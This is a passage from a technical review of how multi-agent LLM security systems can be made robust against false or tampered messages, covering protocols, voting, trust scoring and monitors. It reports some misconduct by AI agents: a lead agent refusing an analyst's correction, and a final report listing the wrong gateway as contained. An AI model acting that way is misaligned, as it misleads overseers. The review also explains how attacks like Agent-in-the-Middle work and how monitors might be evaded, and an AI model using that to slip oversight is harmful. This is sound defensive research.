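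Signatures cannot guarantee agreement in every communication structure. In a star, the specialists can reach each other only through the manager. A compromised manager can withhold one specialist's order from the others, and Lamport and colleagues show that nothing guarantees agreement when every path runs through a traitor. A second route between the specialists that bypasses the manager would fix this. Ordinary code should relay and count the orders, because a language model could misquote an order or follow an instruction inside it.

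Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the order was right. If a compromised agent signs the same false order for everyone, B and C will agree on it.

### What A2A requires

Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, treats agents much like ordinary web services. In production, they must use encrypted connections and authenticate every request, and a client should check the server's certificate. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by an open-source project for connecting agents, adds that an agent must check on every request whether the caller may see or change the task in question.

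The A2A specification defines signatures only for Agent Cards, and they are optional. Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or in a different order, which would produce different signatures. The signer therefore puts the card, without the signature, into a standard form before signing it, and the client does the same before checking the signature. The client should verify at least one signature before it trusts a card.

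Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that signing an agent card protects its content but does not show whether its publisher can be trusted. An impostor can sign a card with its own key, so the client still has to decide which organisations to give work to.

Individual A2A messages have no signature field. AGNTCY lists what a message contains: identifiers for the message, the task and its context, the sender's role, the content, references to other tasks, and space for extensions. A developer could add signatures through an extension, but two companies would have to agree on the same one. Without it, when the orchestrator relays the triage agent's findings, the agent receiving them has no standard way to check that they match what the triage agent sent. This is the Byzantine generals problem with unsigned messages.

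A2A also allows an agent to deliver the same notification more than once. Ghumare advises developers to make sure repeats do no harm. An agent can safely carry out "isolate server 7" twice, but not "restart server 7". A receiver that records which messages it has handled can ignore both accidental repeats and an attacker's replays.

Replay can also affect approvals. An A2A agent can pause a task and ask for authorisation, and other agents can pass the request up a chain until it reaches a person. The protocol does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it, and there is no standard way to tie it to one task. An agent must not assume that an approval also covers later messages, but each developer has to build the check that enforces this.

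Software does not necessarily enforce what the specification requires. The *Security Guide* for A2A's .NET toolkit makes application developers responsible for HTTPS, authentication and authorisation.

### What MCP requires, and what servers do

MCP is less strict. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, makes authorisation optional. A server that supports it over HTTP should use OAuth 2.1, a standard in which a separate service issues the client a token, which the client attaches to every request. A tool that runs on the same machine as the agent should instead take its credentials from its local environment.

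Where authorisation is in use, each token must name the server it is for. Servers must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens they receive. A compromised log-search tool therefore cannot reuse an agent's token to send commands to the firewall.

These are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests with a stolen token look legitimate, and recommends tokens that expire quickly. A token proves only that the caller may make requests. It does not depend on the content of the request, so the encrypted connection has to protect that content against alteration.

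Many servers do not use these protections. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers, and 3,233 of them (about 41%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers and found that 380 (92%) lacked OAuth. The second figure is higher partly because it includes servers that use a fixed token or key instead, but in the flaws that study reported, such tokens were often predictable or empty.

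*Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating system commands and required no credentials. These scans cover public servers of every kind but not those inside company networks, so they are weak evidence about SOCs, though they do show how often developers skip an optional protection.

### Giving each agent an identity

All of these checks depend on knowing which key belongs to which agent. Companies already give programs their own credentials, known as workload identities, so that the programs do not have to use a person's login. Agents can have workload identities too.

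AGNTCY builds on the identity systems that companies already use, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta. Each agent gets its own registration and credentials. It also gets a badge, a signed document that contains its description, for example its Agent Card. Another organisation can verify the badge without a previous relationship, though it still has to decide whether to trust the badge's issuer.

Giving each agent its own key limits the damage if one is stolen. If five agents share a key, a thief can impersonate all of them, and the operator has to disconnect the whole team to stop the thief. With separate keys, the operator can revoke the stolen one and keep the other four agents running. Investigators can also see in the logs which agent sent an order.

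AGNTCY's system can also check an agent's permissions at each call, so an administrator's change takes effect on the next call rather than when a token expires. This matters during an intrusion, when an operator may have only seconds to cut off a compromised agent.

### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate hosts guidance on AI agents that it wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It warns that attackers could eavesdrop on agents or alter, replay and spoof their messages. Its recommendations cover most of the steps in the protected warning:

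- Give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates.
- Keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are actually running, and refuse any agent or key that is not in it.
- Use mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services.
- Sign authorised commands, and check the integrity and freshness of messages before using them.
- Ask for fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

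Mutual TLS does not prevent a sender from later denying a message, although the guidance recommends it "to ensure non-repudiation". Both ends of the connection hold the session keys, so the receiver's record of the conversation cannot prove to anyone else what the sender sent. Signing commands, which the guidance recommends separately, does provide that proof. An organisation that adopted only mutual TLS would miss this benefit, which the generals problem shows.

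Agents should also prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This would expose an intruder who had replaced an agent's software, but not text planted to mislead a language model, because such text leaves the code unchanged.

The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Isolating a company's servers is unlikely to qualify, so a SOC that followed the advice strictly could let agents sort alerts and gather evidence, but not contain an intrusion by themselves.

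For planning, the guidance refers readers to threat lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 has a separate entry for insecure communication between agents. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their list of 193 threats in response to NIST's 2026 request for public comments on the security of AI agents. They scored 16 security frameworks against the list, and OWASP's agentic initiative scored highest, at 65.3%.

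That percentage probably overstates OWASP's coverage, because the scale seems to run from 1 to 3, so a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. If the lowest score counted as 0%, OWASP would get about 48%, which fits the finding that no framework covered most of any category. The comparison measures what the documents mention and does not show whether organisations that follow them are safer.

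### Preparing for quantum computers

Most of today's signatures and key exchanges rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. ES256 and RS256, the two algorithms that A2A gives as examples for signing cards, both have this weakness. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Tags and encryption that use a shared secret key are much less exposed, and long keys are generally considered sufficient protection.

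Secrecy is the more urgent problem for agent channels, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a suitable computer exists. An order to isolate server 7 will no longer matter by then, but the same messages may describe the network's layout or flaws that the company never fixed. A signature only has to be secure when B checks it, because a forgery made years later cannot change what B did. Long-lived signing keys are an exception, especially in vehicles and other equipment that stays in service for decades.

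Post-quantum signatures are also large. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ES256. Signing an eight-bit message would make it 2,421 times as long, so agents that exchange such messages should sign only when they set up session keys and use tags after that. For written reports and containment orders, the extra two kilobytes hardly matter.

A SOC can prepare for the switch by listing the algorithms its agents use, including those inside vendors' products, and making sure it can replace those algorithms without rebuilding the team of agents.

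## Detecting and outvoting false messages

Cryptography cannot detect a report that is authentic but false. If agent A sends one, agent B can judge it only by its content, A's past behaviour and the messages of other agents.

Researchers have tried training teams of agents to depend less on any one channel, letting agents outvote false messages, and scoring how much trust each message or sender deserves. These methods work best when several agents have information about the same thing, but in network defence often only one does.

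### Training with blocked channels

If a few channels carry most of a team's communication, a false message on one of them can do a lot of damage. Ma and colleagues therefore retrain the team against an opponent that closes channels.

1. They begin with a team that has already learned its task and a rule for who sends messages to whom.
2. They train the opponent, which can close the channel between any two agents at every step. With nine agents, it has 36 channels to choose from. It earns more when the team does badly and when it closes few channels, so it learns which ones matter most.
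3. They retrain the communication rule while the opponent keeps closing channels, which forces the agents to find other ways to share information.

Ma and colleagues tested the retrained teams against an attacker that sent false messages, which the opponent never does. The attacker had been trained by reinforcement learning to find the messages that harmed the team most. The table shows how often teams using one communication method, T2MAC, completed their task.

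| Task | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle | 81.2% | 27.8% | 83.7% | 60.4% |
| Navigation | 87.4% | 30.1% | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| Traffic junction | 91.7% | 45.8% | 93.8% | 70.4% |
| Hunting | 88.6% | 37.9% | 90.7% | 66.3% |

Retraining recovered a little over half of the performance lost to the attack, and the retrained teams also did slightly better than before when there was no attack. In the StarCraft task, retraining almost doubled the traffic on the least-used channel and reduced it by about a tenth on the busiest. Average traffic hardly changed, so the agents did not need to send more messages.

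Training against false messages has been less successful. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues took turns training an agent and an attacker that could replace two of the messages the agent received. The agent became no more robust than one without this training, and under strong attacks it sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. They suspect it could not adapt because the changes were large and it did not know which messages were false. A closed channel may be easier to learn from because it looks the same every time.

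Spreading communication over more channels only helps if another agent can supply the missing information. If agent A is the only one that can see server 7, every report about the server starts with A, whatever route it takes.

### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun and colleagues had better results with voting. They train an agent to act on its own observations and only $k$ randomly chosen messages. Once trained, the agent works out what it would do if it had received only each possible group of $k$ messages, and takes the most common action. If its actions are numbers, such as a speed, it takes the median. A false message can affect only the groups that contain it.

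In a team of $N$ agents, each receives $N-1$ messages. Suppose $C$ of them are false. For actions that are numbers, the guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The median then always lies within the range of actions that clean groups support. The condition works out this way for five agents, as in CAGE 4, when one of the four incoming messages is false.

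| Messages per group | Groups | Clean groups | Clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | No |

Network defenders usually choose between separate actions, such as analysing a machine or blocking a subnet. In this case, the winning action needs more votes than there are groups containing a false message:

$$\text{votes} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

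When each message gets one vote, an action needs only two votes to win, so two honest teammates whose messages support the same action are enough. When each pair of messages gets one vote, the winning action needs four of the six votes. Only three pairs contain no false message, so an attacker who makes the other three support a different action can force a tie.

A team of five therefore has to consider messages one at a time to keep the guarantee, so the agent can't combine one teammate's report of a port scan with another's report of an infected machine, even if the two together would reveal an intrusion. If two of the four messages are false, no group size keeps the guarantee. A team of nine can consider messages in pairs and tolerate two false ones, because 15 of the 28 pairs contain no false message.

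The guarantee is only that at least one clean group supports the chosen action, and that group may have lacked the information needed to choose well.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents that helped each other find food and ten distributors that shared information about demand. When the method used pairs of messages, one or two false ones made little difference to the results. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, the agents still did better than undefended ones.

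Ma and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they tested the same method. In the StarCraft task, it raised the success rate under attack only from 27.8% to 37.6%. Their agents send messages selectively, so there may often have been too few honest messages to outvote the false ones. Each group also found that its own method worked best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

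Voting takes extra computation. An agent in a team of ten has to make 36 trial decisions, one for each pair of the nine messages it receives. A small neural network can do this quickly, but a language-model agent would need 36 calls to its model for one decision. It could sample a few groups of messages instead, but this would weaken the guarantee. In a team of nine, if two of the messages an agent receives are false, a random pair contains no false message only 54% of the time.

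### When a true warning loses the vote

Suppose only agent A sees a port scan and warns agent B, while three other agents truthfully report seeing nothing. If B considers the messages one at a time, A's warning is outvoted three to one, just as a false warning would be.

Sun and colleagues' method relies on honest messages usually containing overlapping information. The CAGE 4 defenders watch separate zones, so their reports may overlap very little. The DIAL agents succeeded because of a warning that only one of them could give. Voting on port scans in a team of five would work only if at least three of B's four teammates could see the same scan, which would require much more monitoring.

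The vote could even help an intruder who controls no agents stay hidden, as long as no more than one agent sees the intruder.

The same idea can help identify a compromised agent. Sun and colleagues considered each message separately and measured how far the resulting action was from the median. In a test with two compromised agents and six honest ones, the compromised agents stood out clearly. Removing a false message before the vote also allows larger groups. With 30 agents and three false messages, the largest safe group grows from five messages to eight once the agent correctly removes one of the false ones. However, an honest agent that is the only one to see an intrusion would also stand out, and B might discard the one message it needs.

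### Keeping a record of each sender

Security engineers faced a similar problem long before language-model agents existed. In a collaborative intrusion-detection network, detection systems on different machines or at different organisations share alerts and ask each other for second opinions. A compromised member can give false answers, so some designs keep a trust score for each member and send members test questions with known answers. However, a member that recognises the test questions can answer them honestly and lie the rest of the time.

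Online marketplaces and file-sharing networks have also used reputation scores for over two decades. *MiniRep* (2026) gives two reasons why these systems do not transfer to debates between language-model agents. A buyer can rate a seller after each purchase, but a debate produces one joint answer, which does not show how much each agent contributed. The older systems also assume that honest behaviour eventually leads to good results, whereas a manipulated debate can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

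If the agents in a security operations center (SOC) wrongly close an alert, the mistake may go unnoticed for months, and the agent that caused it keeps its good record in the meantime.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes stricter rules for keeping score. An agent's trust changes only when someone or something outside the team has judged whether it was right. It also applies to one subject at a time, so an agent that is good at writing code gets no credit for it when it gives medical advice. For important decisions, the system uses a cautious estimate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

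$$T = \frac{2r + z^2 - z\sqrt{z^2 + 4r(n-r)/n}}{2(n + z^2)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of correct reports, $n$ is the total number of reports and $z = 1.96$. An agent that was right 9 times out of 10 gets a score of 0.60, while one that was right 90 times out of 100 gets 0.83. An impostor therefore cannot earn high trust with a few correct reports.

An agent's trust score also moves halfway back to a neutral 0.5 for every 30 days it is inactive, so 0.9 becomes 0.7 after a month. This limits how long an attacker who takes over an inactive agent can exploit its reputation. It does not protect against an active agent that reports honestly for a year and then sends one false message when the intruder needs it.

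### Reading the model's attention

Some researchers examine the message itself. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores a message by how a language model processes it. Its lead author, Pengfei He, also led the work on Agent-in-the-Middle.

As a language model processes text, it gives each earlier piece of text a weight, known as attention. Components called heads calculate many sets of these weights in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. For each message, He and colleagues average each head's attention to it, which gives 32 numbers. Untrustworthy messages generally received more attention than trustworthy ones, and different heads responded to different faults.

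They then trained six simple classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, most of which had exactly one fault. The table shows how often each classifier flagged messages with and without the fault it looks for.

| Fault | Flagged with the fault | Flagged without it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 99% | 2% |
| Unclear | 98% | 9% |
| Badly written | 95% | 6% |
| Illogical | 95% | 9% |
| Biased | 93% | 10% |
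| Factually wrong | 91% | 33% |

Because there are many false alarms about facts, the system sends uncertain cases to another language model that can search the web. It discards any message that fails any of the six criteria.

He et al. tested this on teams of four to six agents with several attacks, including Agent-in-the-Middle. The system flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages and 7% to 10% of clean ones. Asking a language model directly whether a message was trustworthy caught only 50% to 68% of malicious messages. In an all-to-all team answering physics questions, the share of refusals that Agent-in-the-Middle caused fell from 94.6% to 23.5%. Each check took about 0.4 seconds.

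When there was no attack, the filter made the teams slightly less accurate. He and colleagues report a loss of under 2%, but in their results the error rate rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

The false alarms would matter more in a SOC, where most messages are presumably true. If one message in 1,000 were false, and the filter caught 85% of false messages and flagged 8% of true ones, it would discard more than 90 true messages, including some warnings, for every false one it caught.

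Most of the six faults also have little to do with the lies that matter in network defence. The false message "Server 7 is clean" is relevant, clear, logical and grammatical. Only the factual check could expose it, and a web search cannot show whether server 7 has an intruder.

He and colleagues also track each sender, and their system removes an agent if the filter flags more than 80% of its messages over 20 questions. This caught the targeted agent in every attack they tried and removed no agents when there was no attack. But an attacker who lied in only half of an agent's messages would stay well below the limit, since the filter would flag just under half of that agent's messages.

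They discuss attackers who know about the filter but did not test the filter against any. They argue that an outsider could not adjust messages to evade it without access to its scores. But the filter runs on a public model, and they have shared the training data and code, so an attacker could build a copy to practise on. Yan and colleagues have shown that attackers trained for stealth can get altered messages past a language model that inspects them. In Paul and Nandy's six-agent study, a cruder check that looks for unusual communication also did little against attacks between agents.

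### Looking inside the sender

A false message can look normal even when something unusual has happened inside the agent that wrote it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, therefore monitor the sender's language model instead of its text. When an agent finishes a response, their system reads the model's internal state, a long list of numbers $h$, and compares it with the average $\mu$ from normal runs:

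$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu)$$

If $\delta$ exceeds 0.12, the system treats the agent as compromised. In tests with planted instructions, false tool results and poisoned memories, it wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attackers and false alarms, was 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. About 50 normal runs were enough to calculate a good average.

Xu and colleagues also measured how isolating suspected agents affects a team's ability to finish tasks. In one test, five specialised agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. With an older defence that removed suspected agents, the share of tasks on which the team produced a final answer, correct or not, fell from 96% to 68%. The researchers' own system keeps a suspected agent in the team, shifts its internal state back towards the normal average and has it answer again. With this system,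 the team produced a final answer on 96% of tasks, and the attack succeeded 5% of the time.

This repair addresses corrupted reasoning. If an intruder has deleted the relevant log entries, making the agent think normally does not bring them back.

The method also needs access to the model's internal state, so a SOC could use it with open models on its own machines but not with agents that run on another company's closed model. An intruder who controlled the agent's machine might be able to send the monitor false numbers.

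A patient attacker could also try to change what counts as normal. In teams that work in rounds, the system updates its average after each round using the agents it has just classified as honest. Small shifts that stay below the threshold could slowly move the average towards the attacker's behaviour. Xu and colleagues consider this difficult to do undetected, but leave it as an open problem.

### Where low trust does not help

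Once a team suspects an agent, it can give that agent's messages less weight. How much this helps depends on the agent's position. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model of how people in a group influence each other's opinions, and reports that the model closely matches the behaviour of language-model teams.

In the model, each honest agent's final opinion is a mixture of its own initial view and what it hears from others. The attacker never changes its opinion. If the honest agents give no weight to their initial views, a single attacker eventually convinces all of them.

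The table shows the attacker's share of the team's average opinion, calculated with the formulas of Abedini and colleagues. It assumes that the team has five agents and that others' views make up half of each honest agent's final opinion. A share of 20% means that the attacker has not influenced any other agent.

| Attacker's position | Others give it 25% of their trust | Others give it 5% |
|---|---|---|
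| Member of an all-to-all team | 36% | 24% |
| Specialist in a star | 28% | 22% |
| Manager in a star | 60% | 60% |

Lowering the attacker's trust score removes most of its influence in the first two positions. Lowering it makes no difference when the attacker is the manager, because the specialists receive messages from no other agent. They can resist only by relying more on their own evidence.

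Abedini and colleagues propose a defence that lowers trust in suspicious agents as the discussion goes on, and report that it also works against attackers who adapt. Making every agent more stubborn would also protect the team, but would make it harder for the agents to agree.

### Making honest agents look guilty

If a team punishes agents that seem unreliable, an attacker can try to get an honest one punished. The Agent-in-the-Middle attack does this as a side effect by altering the messages an honest agent receives. The sender records used by He and colleagues led to that agent's removal every time. This stopped the attack, but the team lost a member whose software was intact. Signed messages would have directed suspicion at the channel instead.

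Signatures do not prevent slander by real members of the team. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests this with language-model agents that rely partly on what others say about a partner when deciding whether to cooperate. Two attackers praised each other, spread false criticism of the honest agents and never cooperated. With most of the models tested, the honest agents compared several reports, discounted the false criticism and still did better than the attackers. The attackers were fairly easy to expose because they behaved badly in every round. A compromised security agent could be harder to expose if it did its job properly until the day of the intrusion.

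An intruder might also damage an agent's track record without sending any messages. It could repeatedly trigger A's alarms and remove the evidence before anyone investigates. Each warning would be true, but an analyst would mark it as a false alarm. By the time the main attack began, B might have learned to ignore A.

These risks are a reason for agents not to respond to a low score the way Blue-17 responded to an invalid signature, by destroying a teammate's software. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes a milder response, in which agents treat a message from a distrusted sender as a claim to verify rather than as evidence. If A has a poor record and reports an intruder on server 7, B would look for evidence that A could not have influenced, such as the firewall's traffic records, before cutting off the server or discarding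 the warning.

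## Limiting what a single message can cause

Some false messages will pass every check, especially if a genuine agent sends them. An operator can still limit the damage by ensuring that no single message can trigger serious harm, even if the receiver believes it. The telecom system is a useful example because Berroubache has published one of its messages and the policy that determines which actions run automatically.

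### The telecom system's message and policy

In Berroubache's InfoQ article, the triage agent sends a message to the detection-engineering agent over A2A. The message names both agents and the task, and includes a novelty score for the pattern, a 90-second deadline and requirements for the new rule, such as a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. It links to facts about the affected equipment instead of stating them, and the receiver looks them up over MCP. An attacker who altered a link could send the agent to the wrong device's records, but could not change the records themselves.

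The reviewer agent receives each proposed action, puts it into a standard form, and submits it to a policy written as code. Four values describe each action.

| Value | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|
| Impact: the share of customer traffic the action could affect if it goes wrong | The agent that proposes the action |
| Confidence that the proposal is correct | The agent that proposes the action |
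| Whether the action is reversible | The type of action |
| Whether a configuration change is valid | The reviewer |

A containment runs automatically only if its impact is at most 0.2%, its confidence is at least 0.9, it is reversible, and the device is not on a list of sensitive equipment. Containments of listed devices always go to an analyst. The policy rejects actions whose impact is over the limit. Anything not covered by these rules goes to an analyst. Berroubache writes that over-limit actions go to an analyst too, but the published code rejects them.

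The article's example is a new detection rule for a device on the sensitive list, with an impact of 0.8% and a confidence of 0.94. This proposal would go to an analyst. Suppose instead that the response agent proposes a reversible containment with the same values for a device that is not on the list. The table shows what the policy would do with this proposal and with a genuine low-impact one, before and after an attacker changes a single number. This analysis is based on the published policy, without testing the running system.

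| Attacker's change | Genuine values | Values the policy receives | Result without the change | Result with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the impact | 0.8%, 0.94 | 0.1%, 0.94 | Rejected | Runs automatically |
| Raise the impact | 0.1%, 0.94 | 0.8%, 0.94 | Runs automatically | Rejected |
| Lower the confidence | 0.1%, 0.94 | 0.1%, 0.60 | Runs automatically | Waits for an analyst |

The first change could cut off four times as much traffic as the limit allows. The second would help an intruder stay on the device, because the code rejects the containment without referring it to anyone. The third delays the containment until an analyst has time to look at it.

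The policy applies its rules correctly in all three cases. Its weakness is that the sender supplies the two numbers that decide the outcome. Berroubache avoids this problem for configuration changes by having the reviewer set the value, so that an agent cannot mark its own change as safe. For the same reason, the sender should not set the impact.

An attacker on the network link could not easily make these changes because, according to the CNCF post, each agent has its own workload identity and uses mutual TLS. The attacker would have to take over the response agent or plant text that leads it to underestimate the impact. In both cases, the reviewer would receive a message that did come from the response agent but contained a false number.

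A second program, Kyverno, checks changes again before they reach the cluster of machines that runs the system. Its published rules reject software from outside the company's own registry, as well as network settings that admit traffic from anywhere. The rules would not catch a containment action that cuts off too much.

The policy also judges each action separately. Ten containments with an impact of 0.19% each would all run, although together they could affect 1.9% of customer traffic. The operator could prevent this with a limit $B$ on the total impact of all containments in force at the same time:

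$$\sum_i b_i \leq B$$

Human approval has the same gap if reviewers see only one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a record that tracks the combined effect of an agent's actions so far and shows the reviewer what the next action would complete.

### Checking claims at the receiver

The reviewer could calculate the impact itself. If 400,000 of the network's 50 million active connections pass through the device, cutting it off could affect 0.8% of connections, whatever number the response agent sent. The reviewer should use only its own result, since taking the higher number would still let an attacker block a containment by overstating the impact. A large difference between the two numbers would also be a reason to investigate the sender.

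This works only if the reviewer gets its traffic data from a source that the response agent cannot change. If both rely on the same false inventory entry, they will make the same mistake.

Confidence is harder to recalculate because it is the agent's opinion of its own proposal. Checking the claim against independent evidence is a better test. If agent A reports an intruder on server 7, agent B could check its own firewall records for unusual connections from that server before accepting the report. Some intrusions leave no such trace, so B should send an unsupported warning to an analyst rather than discard it.

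Language models do not reliably make this check on their own. In the simulated incidents of *OpenSec*, agents retrieved trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% to 54.2% of their containment actions, depending on the model. In 45% to 82.5% of incidents, they took at least one containment action against the wrong target. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may check more reliably. Code could enforce the check for any model by blocking the isolation of a machine until the agent has retrieved trusted evidence about it.

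Code can also be better than a language model at checking a decision against fixed rules. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator turned a user's requirements into conditions that a program could test, and other agents then made the decision. On the same decisions by a small model, the program caught 78.7% of violations, compared with 59.0% for a language-model checker.

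The program depends on the conditions being correct. When the researchers planted one line that corrupted the conditions before the orchestrator's list was signed, the share of decisions that broke the user's requirements rose from 11–17% to 37.5–97.2%, depending on the model. A stricter check on the conditions blocked all of these attacks, but it also refused 11–46% of harmless requests. In a SOC, refusals on that scale would delay many legitimate containment actions.

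A sender can also attach evidence to its claims. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system in which a separate service records what each agent does in a log that the agent cannot edit. When an agent claims that a test passed or a person approved an action, it includes the matching records. The receiver checks them and classes the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts an agent's own report as proof.

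Ghosh tested this with 712 false messages. A receiver using plain A2A accepted all of them, while one using the new system accepted ten. Checking a message took about a millisecond. Ghosh designed both the system and the false messages, so other kinds of false messages might get through more often.

All ten successful lies used old evidence. For example, a test passed, then failed after someone changed the code, and the sender presented only the first result. A malware scan that found nothing on server 7 an hour before the intruder arrived could mislead a security agent in the same way. Ghosh recommends that receivers reject evidence that is too old or predates the last relevant change. Even a recent scan proves only that the scan ran and what it found, and it could have missed an intruder.

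Evidence of a mistake helps only if it can change the decision. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a SOC exercise in which the lead agent contained the wrong VPN gateway. An analyst agent found the mistake in its own records and named the right machine, but the lead refused to change the target. The analyst's final report still listed the wrong gateway as contained. A policy outside both agents could have sent the disagreement to a person.

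### False all-clears

The telecom policy checks only proposed actions so, like human approval in Microsoft Perception, it cannot catch a false all-clear.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) limits this kind of error in a simulated security operations center. Ordinary software gives each alert a risk score before a language model reads it. Alerts with a score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model can close the others only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

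Without these limits, language models dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks they saw. In the complete system, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Of the 25 attacks left to the model in the first three simulations, it wrongly closed none, but it wrongly closed four attacks in three new simulations. As in the telecom system, the model estimates its own confidence, but here it cannot lower the risk score, so a persuasive message cannot make it close the most serious alerts.

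### Formats, roles and permissions

A strict message format could restrict the impact field to numbers from 0 to 100 and the device field to names in the inventory. This would exclude planted instructions and impossible values, such as an impact of −5%, which the published limits would allow. A false value within the allowed range, such as 0.1 in place of 0.8, would still be accepted.

A team can also separate the agent that reads outsiders' text from the one that acts. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested formats and separation individually and together. They began with 649 planted instructions that had made a single email agent send unauthorised messages. In the separated version, one agent read and summarised the emails, and only the other could send messages.

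| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Structured format, one agent | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free text | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured format | 0% |

Separation helped far more than the format did. But 63.7% of the summaries from the version that combined the two still contained some of the planted material, and nobody tried to write attacks against the new design.

The result probably overstates the benefit for a SOC. The email agents' task was to summarise, so the second agent had little reason to send anything, whereas a response agent receives reports in order to act on them. Separation would stop the log reader from isolating a server itself, but a false report that server 7 is infected could still lead the response agent to isolate that server.

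The response agent's permissions therefore matter too. It might be allowed to isolate one ordinary server at a time, but not to change every firewall rule or disable administrators' accounts. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommends separate roles for reading, coordinating and acting, and says that agents should not be able to change their own permissions. It suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and approval by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Approvals by several agents add little if the agents all rely on one shared record.

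Agents often have more access in practice than their documented permissions suggest. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file, which an attacker might have been able to read by misleading the agent. In the company's new design, a separate program holds the keys and makes requests for the agent, and the agent can contact only approved addresses. Maiti considers written instructions to the model the weakest of the four layers of defense, because the model may not follow them.

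An AI agent carried out the audit. It could log in to all nine machines, so it was the most valuable agent to attack. Security agents often need this kind of access. An operator can reduce the risk by giving one agent permission to inspect machines and another permission to repair them.

### Preferring actions that can be undone

An action that is easy to undo needs less evidence. Suppose that agent B thinks server 7 is compromised with probability $p$. Isolating it would prevent a loss $L$ if B is right and cause a cost $C$ if B is wrong. Isolation is worthwhile if

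$$pL > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that briefly isolating the server prevents a loss of 19 if the warning is true and causes a loss of 1 if it is false. B should then isolate the server when the probability that the warning is true is above 5%. If B could only wipe the server, and an unnecessary wipe caused a loss of 19, the threshold would be 50%. The same warning can therefore justify a temporary block but not a permanent deletion.

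*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) applies this rule to a SOC agent. Without supervision, the agent can take only reversible actions, and it must supply a script to undo each one. The system first tries the action on a copy of the network, which might show that isolating a machine would disconnect the only working DNS server. This helps only if the copy matches the real network.

A reversible action can still do lasting harm. Reconnecting an isolated telecom device does not bring back an emergency call that failed in the meantime. An attacker could also trigger many short isolations in a row, so the operator should limit their total length as well as their number.

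Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe a false alarm in which staff carry out a planned data move that renames many files on an application server. An agent mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which interrupts a service that customers use. Under the rules they propose, an agent may advise but not act if its information about planned changes is missing or out of date. An agent also loses its permission to act automatically if a rehearsal of the recovery fails. The paper illustrates these rules with scenarios and does not measure their effect.

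An order to undo an action is also a message, so it can be false or arrive late. A false "reconnect server 7" could let an intruder back in, so B should check it as carefully as the order to isolate the server. In tests of a smart-home system, *Airlock* (2026) found that even commands to contain a faulty agent could be slow. At the busiest site, the slowest 1% took 2.3 seconds or more. Some of the actions these commands were meant to prevent began seconds after the alert.

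### Asking a person

Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions that are hard to undo, but it takes time. In Canale's simulation, human review contained 32 cases in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment handled only 17, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and about two of the 16 actions it took each day targeted harmless activity. By CrowdStrike's figures, the average intruder reaches a second machine in 29 minutes, so an analyst working at the median speed would only just be in time, and neither method would stop the fastest intruders.

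Temporary containment can reduce this delay. The agent immediately isolates the machine for a short period, and an analyst decides whether to extend the isolation. This suits ordinary laptops better than equipment on the telecom system's sensitive list, where even a brief interruption may be too harmful.

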